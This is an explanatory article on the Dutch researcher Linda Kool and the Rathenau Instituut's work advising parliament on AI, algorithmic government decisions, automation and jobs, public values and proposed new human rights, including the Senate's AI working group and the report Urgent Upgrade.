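# Linda Kool and the Rathenau Instituut on governing digital technology and AI in the Netherlands

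## Who Linda Kool is and how the Rathenau Instituut advises parliament

Linda Kool is a Dutch researcher who coordinates work on the digital society at the Rathenau Instituut, a public research institute in The Hague. The institute studies how science and technology affect people's lives and advises the Dutch parliament on these effects. Kool's subjects include artificial intelligence (AI), robots, surveillance technology, smart cities and quantum computing. Most of her publications are joint reports published under the institute's name.

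Kool came to AI from the social sciences. According to the Rathenau Instituut's staff page *Linda Kool MSc MA*, she studied social science informatics in Amsterdam and followed a master's programme in Maastricht and Oslo on society, science and technology in Europe. She then worked at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, on the social implications of new information technology, and moved to the institute in 2012 as a senior researcher. The undated staff page lists her as a coordinator. In 2022 the institute had six research teams, each headed by a coordinator. She also sits on UNESCO's expert group on AI and on the digital transition committee of the Social and Economic Council, where employers, unions and independent experts advise the government. She is fourth author on Wals, Karstens and colleagues' *Signals for the Future* (2025), written after the Dutch intelligence service asked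 the institute how the service could keep protecting the country as technology changes the way people communicate.

### The institute and its vocabulary

The institute is named after Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who chaired a government commission on automation and the social effects of microelectronics at the end of the 1970s. In 1986 the minister of education and science set up a permanent body for such questions, the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, which became the Rathenau Instituut in 1994. In *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017), the institute's evaluation committee wrote that its purpose was to clarify social and ethical issues early, so that everyone with a stake could join the discussion and experts would not settle it alone.

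Technology assessment is research on the likely social, ethical and legal effects of a technology, done to inform public debate and political decisions. For example, a researcher might ask whom the police will watch with a facial recognition camera, and on what legal ground. Technology assessment does not include an engineer's check of whether the camera recognises the right face.

Three other terms recur in Kool's work. Digitisation is the spread of digital technology through society, including robots, sensors, platforms, algorithms and AI. Public values are the things a society considers important enough to protect systematically, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity. Governance is how government, parliament, supervisors, companies, researchers and civil society together steer a technology. It is wider than "government" because parliament can pass a privacy law,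 but a supervisor has to enforce it and a company has to build a product that complies.

The Rathenau Instituut's founding decree instructs it to put the social aspects of science and technology on the agenda, stimulate debate about them and support political decision-making, according to the summary in its self-evaluation for 2017–2022. Since 2004 the institute has also studied how the Dutch science system works. The decree also requires an outside committee to evaluate the institute every five years, according to the Staatscourant's *Instellingsbesluit Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut 2017* (2017).

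The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds the institute, as the research firm Dialogic noted in *Evaluation Rathenau Institute* (2018), and the minister appoints members of its board. Given these ties to the state, the institute's independence depends on who decides what its researchers study and write. The board adopts a work programme every two years, after what EPTA, the European network of such institutes, calls a process of societal consultation in *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*. Administratively, the institute belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, which must guarantee its independence and has no control over the content of its studies. By 2017 the academy had tired of this arrangement because the institute does no basic research, and that year's evaluators recommended a separate foundation. In 2023 the academy still administered the institute.

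### From a question to a piece of advice

The two chambers of the Dutch parliament need different things from an adviser. The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) has 150 directly elected members, who question ministers every week and can amend bills. The Senate (Eerste Kamer) has 75 members, elected by the provincial councils, and can only accept or reject bills the House has passed. Senators mainly ask whether a bill is lawful, whether officials can carry it out and whether it can be enforced.

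The institute aims to spend about 80% of its plannable capacity on its own work programme and keep the rest for outside requests and current events. Requests come by several routes. A chamber of parliament can adopt a motion asking the government to commission a study, as the Senate did with the motion behind *Urgent Upgrade*, the institute's 2017 report on public values. A ministry can request a study itself, as the interior ministry later did on generative AI. A parliamentary committee can also ask the institute directly, without a motion or a ministry's involvement, as the institute stressed in an introductory leaflet for new members of the House.

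Once a project starts, the team writes a plan that states the effect it hopes to have and the form the result will take. The researchers read the literature, interview people who know the field and often hold workshops. Staff who keep in contact with parliament and each ministry make sure the result arrives in time to be useful. The result may be a full report, a "message to parliament" (a short text sent to members before a debate) or a position paper like the one the institute wrote for a House committee in 2022. Researchers also speak at round tables and technical briefings when asked. The institute also informs both chambers on its own initiative, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *About us* page.

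### The Senate's working group on AI

One project shows the whole process, and Kool was present for part of it. In autumn 2020 the Senate's committee for justice and security set up a working group on AI. The senators wanted to know what their chamber could do about the growing role of algorithms in government decisions, and they asked the institute for support.

The first result was the Rathenau Instituut's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* ("A grip on algorithmic decision-making in government"), a preparatory note of March 2021. It covers both rule-based systems, which follow if-then instructions written by people, and learning systems, which find patterns in data and calculate, for example, the chance that someone has committed fraud. The institute worried that nobody can follow how these systems reach a result, that they leave officials little room to deal with unusual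 cases, and that they can violate rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

The most useful part of the note is about turning law into code, a step that is easy to overlook. A programmer can copy a law almost line by line if it gives exact amounts, like the Dutch rules on how much income creditors must leave a debtor. But if a law lets an official withdraw a permit when the defects are serious enough, the programmer has to decide what counts as serious. Parliament neither sees nor votes on that policy choice.

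Some systems never reach the Senate. The Dutch police introduced their Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crimes will occur, under an existing law on police data, so senators had no bill to examine. SyRI, a system that profiled citizens to detect fraud, was based on a law that the Senate could have weighed. A court later stopped SyRI because its intrusion on citizens' rights was out of proportion to the public benefit.

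Kool attended a closed session of the working group on 18 May 2021 with two colleagues, Jurriën Hamer and Roos de Jong, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van de besloten bijeenkomst van de werkgroep AI* (2021). Three outside experts gave presentations. They were Albert Meijer, a professor of public management in Utrecht, the computer scientist Frank van Harmelen and the legal scholar Marlies van Eck. Meijer advised the senators to look beyond the algorithm itself and regulate how organisations use it. In his own research, he said, Amsterdam police had more freedom to depart from the Crime Anticipation System than Berlin police had with a similar system. The Senate later published the minutes with its *Verslag van drie deskundigenbijeenkomsten* (2021), the report of three public expert meetings that followed on 5, 12 and 26 October.

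The Rathenau Instituut had considerable influence on those meetings and was open about it. In its closing note of September 2022, *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming*, it explained that it had given the working group a long list of experts and that the two had made the final choice from it together. The experts for the two later meetings wrote two-page papers, and the institute commented on these and on their slides to make each view clear and keep the speakers to the subject of the Senate's role. The speakers did not always give way. Catholijn Jonker, an AI professor at Delft and Leiden, told the first meeting that she had discussed with the institute whether one slide should stay in. She kept the slide, which showed how hard it is to find out what a neural network knows. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2021) lists eight senators as present that morning, at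 a session meant for all 75.

The closing note arranges the experts' proposals under the four questions that the institute had drawn up in March 2021.

| Question for the Senate | Main options in the closing note |
|---|---|
| How can the law cover algorithmic decisions more firmly? | Require an impact assessment and a report on it; set legal standards for explanation; ban some automated decisions |
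| Is the intrusion on rights in proportion to the benefit? | Keep an evaluation document up to date; set up a Senate committee for digital affairs; give parliament more staff |
| Can officials deviate and supervisors check? | Ask the government for a yearly "data budget" |
| What can the Senate do after it has passed a law? | Require evaluations; let laws expire unless an evaluation is favourable |

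The model for the note's standards on explanation is French. An authority in France must disclose how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and which parameters it used and how they were weighted in that case. The data budget, an idea of Arjan Widlak and Martiene Branderhorst, would be an annual overview of all government data flows and how they have changed, since no one currently has a complete overview. The argument for laws that expire is that little is known about a system's effects when parliament votes on it. The institute had found few signs that SyRI improved fraud detection.

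The note leaves the political choice to the Senate, but the institute added that national legislators still have plenty to do under European law. It also rejected the common complaint that technology moves too fast for the law. It argued that developers have to deal with existing law from the start, and that the problems legislators care about, such as the power of large platforms or the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decision, last for years. It also pointed out that companies had adapted their technology to the EU's privacy law.

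This is a good reply to fatalism, but it proves less than the institute supposed, because it is harder to legislate for a new product than for a stable problem. ChatGPT came out two months later. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them, which they did before the law took effect.

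The Senate asked the state secretary for digitalisation to respond to the institute's advice. According to the interior ministry's memo *Reflectie op notities van Eerste Kamer over AI en algoritmen* (2023), the reply took up the institute's options one by one. In the plenary debate that followed on 21 March 2023, one senator feared that a separate digital committee would cause all the other committees to lose knowledge, a risk the closing note had also raised. Gala Veldhoen, who had led the working group with Jeroen Recourt, answered that the House's own committee had not found this to be a problem (Eerste Kamer, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, 2023). By 2024 she was chairing the Senate's new vaste commissie voor Digitalisering (standing committee for digitalisation), and a letter she signed cited the institute's 2021 note.

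A week after the debate, the Senate adopted a motion by Recourt, with only two parties against (Eerste Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, 2023). *Motie van het lid Recourt c.s.* (2023) asked the government to state which values and conduct in a democracy under the rule of law must always remain a matter of human action. The government also promised that its guidance on algorithms for public bodies would include practical overviews by the institute (Eerste Kamer, 2024). Veldhoen's own motion concerned how parliament should handle laws that algorithms will carry out. In December 2025 the government was still reporting on its follow-up (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

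The advice can be clearly traced, but its effect is harder to judge. The House had set up its digital committee in the spring of 2021, and the Senate might have followed that example without any note. Kool's personal contribution is even harder to determine because the closing note lists no individual authors.

### What the evaluators found

The education minister recalled in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2018) that the institute's low profile in parliament had been one of the larger concerns in the evaluation of 2006–2011, but said that visibility and requests had since increased. The 2017 evaluators praised the institute as impartial and approved of its studies not making recommendations. They were less sure about scientific quality because they lacked clear criteria for judging it.

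The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023) was more positive than the previous committee's evaluation. It found that the institute had a "significant impact" on politics, science and society. Its best example is *Urgent Upgrade*, which became an important basis for the government's 2018 digitalisation strategy. The committee also said the institute should define "public values" more clearly, since much of its work rests on the term. It found that even people involved with the institute could not always see how it chose its priorities, and that the institute was somewhat removed from the European policy agenda, although much of the relevant law comes from Brussels.

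The verdict deserves some caution because much of the evidence came from the institute itself. The committee worked from the institute's self-evaluation, which had more than fifty annexes, and spent a day questioning staff. It held only a few outside interviews because the institute had already commissioned a stakeholder survey from Berenschot, the consultancy that also provided the committee's secretary. The praise may still be right, but the committee did not trace a set of decisions to see which would have turned out differently without the institute's work.

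The Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023*, counts 497 mentions in official parliamentary documents that year. This count alone does not show the institute's impact, and the committee advised it to judge its impact in qualitative ways too. Some mentions are signs that the institute's work was used, as when a member of the House adopted its definition of disinformation. Others suggest that its work was disregarded. Barbara Kathmann, a Labour member, urged colleagues to read the institute's report on data centres and then the government's response, which she compared to a film review by someone who had not seen the film.

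In the same annual report the chair of the board, Maria Henneman, passed on the evaluators' advice to be less modest, join public debate more forcefully and take a position as an interpreter of events. This advice is in tension with the restraint that earlier evaluators had praised. In 2023 the institute also launched the Rathenau Scan, a format that gives a quick overview of the main social concerns about an emerging technology. The first three scans covered quantum technology, immersive technology and generative AI.

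## What digital systems do to work, public values and human rights

Between 2015 and 2017 Kool worked on three studies of how digital technology affects people. The studies began with questions from the House of Representatives about jobs, the Senate about ethics and the Council of Europe about human rights.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In 2013 the Oxford economists Frey and Osborne predicted that computers or robots could take over nearly half of all American jobs within twenty years. The Brussels think tank Bruegel put the share of Dutch jobs at risk at 49.5%. The Dutch minister of social affairs gave a worried speech about robots in September 2014. The House's committee for social affairs and employment commissioned the Rathenau Instituut to study the scientific evidence on the matter. It sent the study to the House in June 2015 with a letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de vaste commissie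 voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015).

Kool and her colleague Rinie van Est edited *Working on the robot society* (2015), for which researchers from the institute, TNO and a foundation for the history of technology reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. *Working on the robot society* treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over. First a manager splits the work into subtasks. Then someone writes down the rules for one of them, like the script that a telemarketer reads out. Once the task follows a script, a cheaper worker abroad can do it, and later a computer can. The study therefore describes offshoring as a first step towards automation. Factories had divided up physical work in this way since about 1910, and from the early 1980s information technology (IT) allowed offices to do the same with mental work.

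Van Est and Kool stressed that the effect of a machine depends on how people organise production. For example, software can enter a bookkeeper's invoices and add up the accounts, leaving only the phone calls to customers who pay late. With the same software, an employer may give the bookkeeper more difficult work to fill the day, or may dismiss two bookkeepers out of three and give all the calls to the one who stays.

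Their firmest finding was that since the 1980s IT had taken over routine office work, which people with mid-level qualifications mostly did. Demand grew for both highly skilled and low-skilled work, which economists call job polarisation. The researchers saw a real chance that inequality would grow further. They also worried about platforms such as Uber, whose drivers are usually not employees and so lack much of the protection that comes with a permanent contract.

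They found less agreement on the total number of jobs. Economists had long held that labour-saving technology destroys jobs only briefly, because the savings are spent elsewhere in the economy and create new work within a year or two. Since 2010, well-known economists had begun to doubt this, arguing that workers who lose income buy less, which shrinks markets and destroys more jobs. Van Est and Kool did not choose between these views. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the government concluded from the study that new technology had so far often eliminated specific jobs in the short term but had led to more jobs in the long term.

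The policy options fell under innovation, education and the sharing of prosperity. Government could invest in digital infrastructure, retrain workers whose jobs were disappearing, involve companies in designing courses, and regulate platforms before they became monopolies. Children should learn programming and skills "in which people differ from computers", such as creativity and communication. In December 2015 Kool and Van Est contributed to a volume by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an advisory body. The WRR (2015) observed that robots were spreading more slowly than forecasters often expected, and wanted developers to aim for machines that make workers more productive instead of replacing as many as possible.

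Ten years later, the analysis of tasks has aged better than the advice on skills. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had given some workers new tasks but had almost no measurable effect on earnings or hours, as one would expect if machines change tasks first and jobs later. American payroll data are less reassuring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, including software development, had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work, while employment of their older colleagues had held up.

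This pattern differs from job polarisation because experience seems to matter more than level of education. It also complicates the Dutch policy options. Van Est and Kool had noted that the Dutch labour market adapts mainly through young people who enter it with new skills, which becomes harder if employers hire fewer beginners. Generative AI now writes code, prose and advertising copy, so neither programming nor creativity is as safe a choice as it appeared in 2015. The Danish result is only limited reassurance because it predates the AI agents of 2026 that carry out long programming tasks by themselves.

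### The loop of measuring, analysing and intervening

Employment is a small part of *Urgent Upgrade*, the report that Kool, Timmer and two colleagues (2017) wrote for the Senate. They argued that digitisation had entered a new phase. Organisations had collected data for decades, but now they could analyse it immediately, use the results to change something in the physical world, measure the effect and adjust again. Kool and her colleagues called this a cybernetic loop, after cybernetics, the study of control through feedback.

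The smart thermostat is their simplest case. An ordinary thermostat also works by feedback: it compares the room temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. A smart one measures the occupants too. It records when they turn up the heating, calculates when they are likely to be at home and warms the house before they arrive. If they turn the heating down again, it uses that as new data. The occupants gain comfort and may save energy, while the manufacturer gets a record of when they are at home and in most cases owns the data.

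Kool and colleagues sorted the resulting problems into seven groups.

| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Surveillance, data protection, use of data for a new purpose | A smart television sends conversations in the living room to another company |
| Autonomy | Freedom of choice, manipulation, paternalism | A fridge replaces the cheese its owner ordered with a low-fat one |
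| Safety and security | Information security, identity fraud, physical safety | A hacker takes over the steering of a car |
| Control over technology | Transparency, accountability, unpredictability | Automated trading systems set off a sudden stock market crash in May 2010 |
| Human dignity | Dehumanisation, loss of skills, unemployment | People come to prefer virtual contact to awkward meetings in person |
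| Equity and equality | Discrimination, exclusion, stigmatisation | Women see fewer advertisements for senior jobs than men with similar profiles |
| Balances of power | Unfair competition, exploitation, dependence on large companies | A platform decides which statements its users may publish |

Privacy problems arise mainly when organisations collect data, while discrimination and a lack of transparency arise mainly when they analyse it. Interventions can threaten autonomy and human control. According to Kool and colleagues, public debate had centred on collection since the 1970s, and the rules and supervisors for privacy and security were better developed than those for the other problems. A law that only restricts data collection does not help a family who agree to every measurement their fridge makes but object when it overrules their shopping list.

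The seven groups came from a literature review. For each technology, the team found about 100 publications, using search terms such as "ethics" and "moral", and kept the 20 to 40 that seemed most relevant. A search like this is a good way to find out what worries scholars, but it cannot show how often the harm occurs. The team acknowledged that it had concentrated on undesirable effects. Some of its examples had already happened, like the stock market crash, while others, like the fridge, were only technically possible.

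### How predictive policing can confirm its own mistake

One of their examples shows how the loop can produce unequal treatment without anyone intending it. Police use software to decide where they need extra officers. More officers in a district notice more offences, the extra records go back into the software, and the software predicts more crime there. Kool and colleagues called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

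Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences a year. For some historical reason, the police send 60 of their 100 patrols to A and 40 to B, and each patrol records one offence. The police then have 60 recorded offences in A and 40 in B, so A appears to have 50% more crime than B, although the two districts are equally safe.

If the police divide next year's patrols in proportion to these records, A gets 60 patrols again and B gets 40. The same records follow, and the false difference never goes away. Any other starting split, such as 90 to 10, would persist in the same way. Now suppose the police go further and move five patrols each year to the district that looks worse.

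| Year | Actual offences in A and B | Patrols and records if patrols follow the records | Patrols and records if the "worse" district gets five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 2 | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 | 65 and 35 |
| 3 | 100 and 100 | 60 and 40 | 70 and 30 |

Under the second policy the recorded gap doubles from 20 to 40 offences in two years, although nothing has changed in either district. A police chief who compared the predictions with the records would conclude that the software worked well.

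The illustration assumes that recorded crime depends entirely on patrols. That is nearly true of drug possession, which officers usually discover themselves, but much less true of burglary, which victims report regardless of where officers patrol. Patrols may also deter offenders, in which case A would become safer than B and still look more dangerous. To detect the error, the police need information from outside their patrols, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime.

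Kool and colleagues described a harsher version in lending. A bank gives a customer with a poor credit score stricter terms, which make the customer more likely to fall behind with payments. The prediction helps to make itself true by damaging the customer's finances, whereas in the policing illustration only the records are wrong.

### Two new human rights

In its work for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, the institute asked whether people need new rights against such systems. A committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments, had requested a background report. *Human rights in the robot age* (Van Est and Gerritsen, 2017) covers self-driving cars, care robots, digital coaches, virtual reality, and the use of AI to sort people into groups and to assist judges.

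Kool assisted with this report but was not an author, although the catalogue of the EPTA network lists her as one, alongside Rinie van Est. The title page names Van Est and Joost Gerritsen, "with the assistance of Linda Kool", and the citation on the institute's own page also credits Van Est and Gerritsen.

Van Est and Gerritsen proposed a right not to be measured, analysed or coached. They used "coaching" to mean influencing behaviour through technology, such as a health app that urges its user to walk more. They argued that people could no longer avoid surveillance on their own. When Dutch consumers objected to shops that tracked their phones over Wi-Fi, two members of the government had told them to switch their phones off. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of all adults in the United States were in a police face recognition database. Politicians discussed such cases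 one at a time, and security or economic interests usually won. Van Est and Gerritsen thought these small decisions added up to a steady loss of anonymity that nobody had debated as a whole.

Van Est and Gerritsen also proposed a right to meaningful human contact, mainly because of care robots. Some researchers believed that a robot could not make up for the loss of human company, and that isolation harmed elderly people physically as well as mentally. Studies of solitary confinement also suggested that isolation was harmful. Van Est and Gerritsen also feared that people with little human contact would lose social and emotional skills. They based this right on the existing right to respect for family life, which includes forming relationships with other people, and the right not to be measured on the older idea of a right to be let alone.

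The institute's director wrote in the preface that the report argued for two "novel" rights. In its more cautious formal recommendations, the institute asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far existing rights already covered these interests. Its main recommendation was a treaty on human rights in the robot age, modelled on the 1997 Oviedo Convention, which protects human dignity in medicine and biology.

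The Assembly unanimously adopted its recommendation on 28 April 2017. PACE's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) proposed guidelines on the recognition of new rights, including the right to refuse profiling, location tracking and influence by a digital "coach". It narrowed the right to human contact to elderly and disabled people, who should be able to choose a human being over a robot in their care. It did not ask for a new treaty. The Assembly cannot bind governments, so the next step was up to the Committee of Ministers, which represents them. The Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) was a polite reply that committed the governments to very little. The ministers broadly agreed with the recommendation, took note of the proposed guidelines and referred mostly to existing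 instruments and to a data protection treaty that they were already revising.

In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, interior minister Ollongren (2018) explained more fully why the Dutch cabinet was not adding new rights. She argued that human rights are worded in open terms and apply online as they do offline, so judges and legislators had enough room for the time being to apply them to new technology. In her view, the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights already protected citizens against covert state surveillance. The EU's new privacy law would protect them against companies by requiring companies to get people's consent and tell them how their data was used. She did not rule out later changes to the law, and had ordered research into algorithms and human rights.

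Ollongren was answering a milder proposal than the one in the English report. She described the right as protection against structural, covert surveillance or influence, whereas Van Est and Gerritsen wanted people to be able to refuse open measurement as well. The milder version is easier to find in existing law.

Later events support her argument about surveillance by the state. The Rathenau Instituut's *Investeer in digitalisering die werkt voor mensen* (2020) notes that the judge who ruled against the fraud-detection system SyRI relied on the existing right to respect for private life. Her argument is weaker for companies, because it depends heavily on consent. Kool and colleagues had already described how people grow tired of giving permission and agree to terms they cannot follow. The privacy policy for one Samsung television was 46 pages long. But a new right would not solve this by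 itself, because a company could ask people to waive it in those same terms.

A later PACE report on AI and work again raised the idea of a treaty, calling for a comprehensive instrument on AI, such as a convention. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature, but it contains neither of the two proposed rights.

Ollongren was more willing to see the lack of a right to human contact as a gap. She called human contact a public value with features of a human right, and promised to include it in a request for advice from the WRR. She also thought EU privacy law partly covered it, because people can ask for human intervention when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. But Van Est and Gerritsen had in mind company, for example for someone in a nursing home, and a civil servant reviewing a benefits decision does not provide that.

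In 2017 the worry was that a care home would replace its nurses with robots, and a right to human contact would let residents demand that contact from the home. The problem has since changed. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* (2026) ("How many pixels is a hug"), participants were uneasy and sometimes indignant about digital friends and partners. They feared that users would become dependent on them and forget how to deal with contradiction, grief and differences between friends. A right to human contact does much less for people who have chosen a digital companion themselves and do not want anyone else.

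## What government, supervisors and companies should do

*Urgent Upgrade* grew out of a Senate debate on the Dutch intelligence services in September 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a motion, co-signed by senators from five other parties, on whether the Netherlands should have a committee to advise on the ethics of digitisation. The interior ministry put the question to the Rathenau Instituut a year later. In February 2017 Kool and her co-authors answered that the senators were right to worry about institutions, but that a committee would not solve the problem.

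### Five blind spots and no committee

The motion did not specify what kind of committee the senators wanted, so Kool and colleagues looked back at how the Netherlands had dealt with biotechnology, information technology, clinical trials and animal experiments. Earlier committees had done different jobs, from advising on the constitution to running a public dialogue on nanotechnology and reviewing medical research on people. In the past, people began to discuss a technology only when they saw it all around them, and adequate rules and supervision then took years or even decades.

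Next, the team mapped who was doing what about digitisation. Researchers usually notice a problem first. Campaigners and advisory councils bring it to politicians' attention, and ministries and parliament make policy. Supervisory bodies, which are public authorities, then check compliance with the law and can act against breaches. Privacy had gone through all these stages. Groups such as Bits of Freedom campaigned on it, the law covered it, and the Dutch data protection authority had had stronger powers to impose fines since January 2016.

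Researchers had described discrimination by software and advisory councils had warned about it, but there was little policy. No established Dutch campaign group had taken up AI. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, where people can take complaints about discrimination, did not mention technology in its strategic plan. Kool and colleagues asked who would notice if software from two producers gave judges different advice on whether a suspect would reoffend, and nobody was clearly responsible for checking.

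They found five blind spots, their term for tasks in protecting public values that existing institutions do not adequately perform. Ministries did not turn new issues into coordinated policy. The Netherlands had barely begun to discuss what robots and AI meant for fundamental rights. Supervisors were unsure how to handle the new issues and needed to consult each other more. Companies took no structural responsibility for the social effects of their products. Citizens and civil society had too few means to push back.

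The team argued that one committee could not fill gaps in so many places. They thought it could even do harm, because ministries and companies might leave difficult issues to it and wait for its advice. They added that they had already done much of the groundwork in their own study.

The argument about parking issues in committees is persuasive, but it also applies to research. By mid-2018 the cabinet's main response to the newer issues was to order more studies, including one on AI and public values from the advisory council WRR. Erik Schrijvers, a WRR researcher, told a House committee that the Dutch were very good at exploring issues and less good at acting on them, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2019). The Rathenau Instituut mainly produces studies itself, so it cannot easily change this.

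### What became of the programme

The team proposed a five-part programme instead of a committee. *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018) then examined what had happened between January 2017 and June 2018.

| Proposal of 2017 | Situation in mid-2018 |
|---|---|
| A working group of ministries to form a government vision and examine fundamental rights | The group existed, and the cabinet had a national strategy, but with few concrete measures on rights and ethics |
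| Stronger supervisory bodies that agree on who does what | Several had wider powers and larger budgets, and they cooperated more |
| A digitisation agreement between government, companies and civil society | Companies had prepared for the EU's new privacy law but showed little initiative on other issues |
| A national debate, started by the government | Debate had grown, largely through the media, lawsuits and a referendum on the intelligence law that five students had forced |
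| Regular debates in both chambers of parliament | Members asked more questions, but neither chamber had a place to discuss the subject as a whole |

The government had made most progress on the parts it could carry out itself. Schrijvers, who was from outside the institute, confirmed the change. He told the House committee that two years earlier ministries had drawn up their plans separately and sometimes quarrelled over them, and he welcomed the cooperation between three of them as a good start. The influence of *Urgent Upgrade* is harder to judge. The supervisors' new powers and budgets followed from new legislation, and the European privacy law would have been adopted without a Dutch report.

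The digitisation agreement fared worst. Its model was the Dutch Energy Agreement, in which more than forty parties promised to lower energy consumption. But a company can't measure its respect for human dignity the way it meters its energy use. Representation was also a problem, since only two of the 27 signatories of an existing manifesto on sustainable digitisation represented citizens. Kool and her co-authors left the agreement out of their 2018 recommendations and appealed to companies' social responsibility instead.

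The most ambitious of the five recommended actions is to make public values the starting point of innovation instead of a check at the end. "Fundamental rights and ethics" was the last section of the government's strategy, and Kool and colleagues feared that the subject would be an afterthought. They preferred the approach of the German government, which had published ethical guidelines that developers could use while designing self-driving cars.

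They also asked the cabinet for a forward-looking agenda, since its policy mostly reacted to incidents such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facial recognition, for instance, was already in people's phones but hardly on the policy agenda. The other actions were to keep investing in supervisors, to have companies assess the ethical effects of a product early enough to change its design, and to encourage technological citizenship, which is people's ability to understand how technology affects them, cope with its risks and take part in decisions about it. The authors also cautioned, more prominently than in 2017, that there are limits to what people can manage by themselves.

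### What virtue can do and what takes a law

Those limits are a main theme of a collection of seventeen short essays by officials, campaigners and academics. In *Decent Digitisation*, Hamer and Kool (2018) derived four virtues from these essays for anyone who builds or buys digital systems. Personalisation means allowing for differences in what people want and can do. Modesty means accepting that some things are better left undigitised. Transparency means letting people find out how a system reaches its decisions, and responsibility means that someone accepts a clearly defined task.

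The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits, is an example of the extra work that modesty requires. Its director of client services, Marije Wolsink, said the agency had moved its services online partly to save money, and had required clients to communicate that way. It then found that some people who could apply for a benefit online could not handle the rest of their business there. The agency dropped the requirement and kept paper forms, a telephone helpdesk and appointments in person, accepting that it would have to maintain two systems.

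The UWV made this choice itself, so a later director who needs to cut costs could reverse it. Another essay, by the National Ombudsman and a colleague, describes a 70-year-old woman called Corry who clicked around on a government website out of curiosity and unknowingly switched all her government post to an online message box. She found out when she received a heavy fine after missing the reminder for her car's annual inspection. A considerate agency might have noticed that she never opened the box, but only a legal right would let her insist on a letter.

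Virtue can guide programmers better than rules where no rule exists yet. In an essay with the ethicist Frans Stafleu, Kool argued that programmers practise a profession, as doctors and lawyers do. Their clients and managers usually cannot follow their work and have to trust them, and real situations are too varied for a rulebook. The toy maker Mattel, for example, scrapped a virtual assistant for children because it conflicted with the company's philosophy, at a time when society had hardly considered such products. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, noted in her contribution that regulation usually comes after the design stage and is then often limited to damage control.

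Virtue does not stop people who are determined to cheat, as Kool and Stafleu noted with the example of the software Volkswagen used to rig emissions tests. They therefore wanted programmers to adopt and enforce a code of conduct, much as the legal profession can disbar a lawyer. In return, the government would leave programmers more freedom.

This is a reasonable bargain, but it would be hard to keep. Anyone may write software without the kind of admission a lawyer needs to the bar, and AI systems now write a good deal of it. A code for programmers would also have to bind the people who order the software and decide whether to release it. The board members of the Dutch association of information professionals made a related point in the same collection. They wanted staff to ask regularly who would win, who would lose and who was most likely to be hurt, but noted that employers seldom give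 them the chance.

Law can also encourage virtue. Hamer and Kool observed that many companies had used the new privacy law as an occasion to seriously discuss what they did with data. In 2018 the threat of fines prompted many of those discussions.

### Existing law, checkable systems and supervisors who cooperate

On algorithms, Kool and her colleagues usually start from existing law. They found that digitisation confuses people about which rules apply, so authorities sometimes hesitate to use rules that would work well. When Uber offered rides with drivers who had no taxi licence, the Dutch transport inspectorate applied the taxi rules and banned the service. At the end of 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber provided transport and not a digital service, which left each country free to set the conditions.

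The institute took the same position in *Versterking kennispositie AI commissie Digitale Zaken* (2022) ("Strengthening knowledge of AI"), a short paper for the House's committee on digital affairs. It wrote that privacy law, administrative law and the rules for sectors such as healthcare already applied to AI, although the many ethical codes published by organisations made AI seem to be developing in a legal vacuum. When the committee asked where the legal gaps were, the institute replied that this only becomes clear for a specific application, and that the cabinet should analyse the gaps and discuss them with the committee.

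The WRR was more ambitious in the AI report to which this paper responded. It agreed that existing rules cover various uses of AI, but argued that the government would need a broader legislative agenda as the technology spread. It compared AI to the car, which came to require seat belts, number plates, insurance and driving tests that nobody could have listed at the start. The institute's method suits a taxi app, which has one purpose and an obvious set of rules, but is less suited to the growing power of a few large companies or to a general-purpose AI model, which has no single application to examine.

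Supervisors can only apply the law to systems they can inspect. Public services increasingly run on software from private companies, and in 2017 Kool and colleagues found that neither the government nor the supervisors had enough information or power to check it. They proposed using the state's position as a customer. Before buying a system, a public body should require that outsiders be able to examine how it works and what effects it has. Developers would then design their systems to allow this from the start, and supervisors would have a standard to test against.

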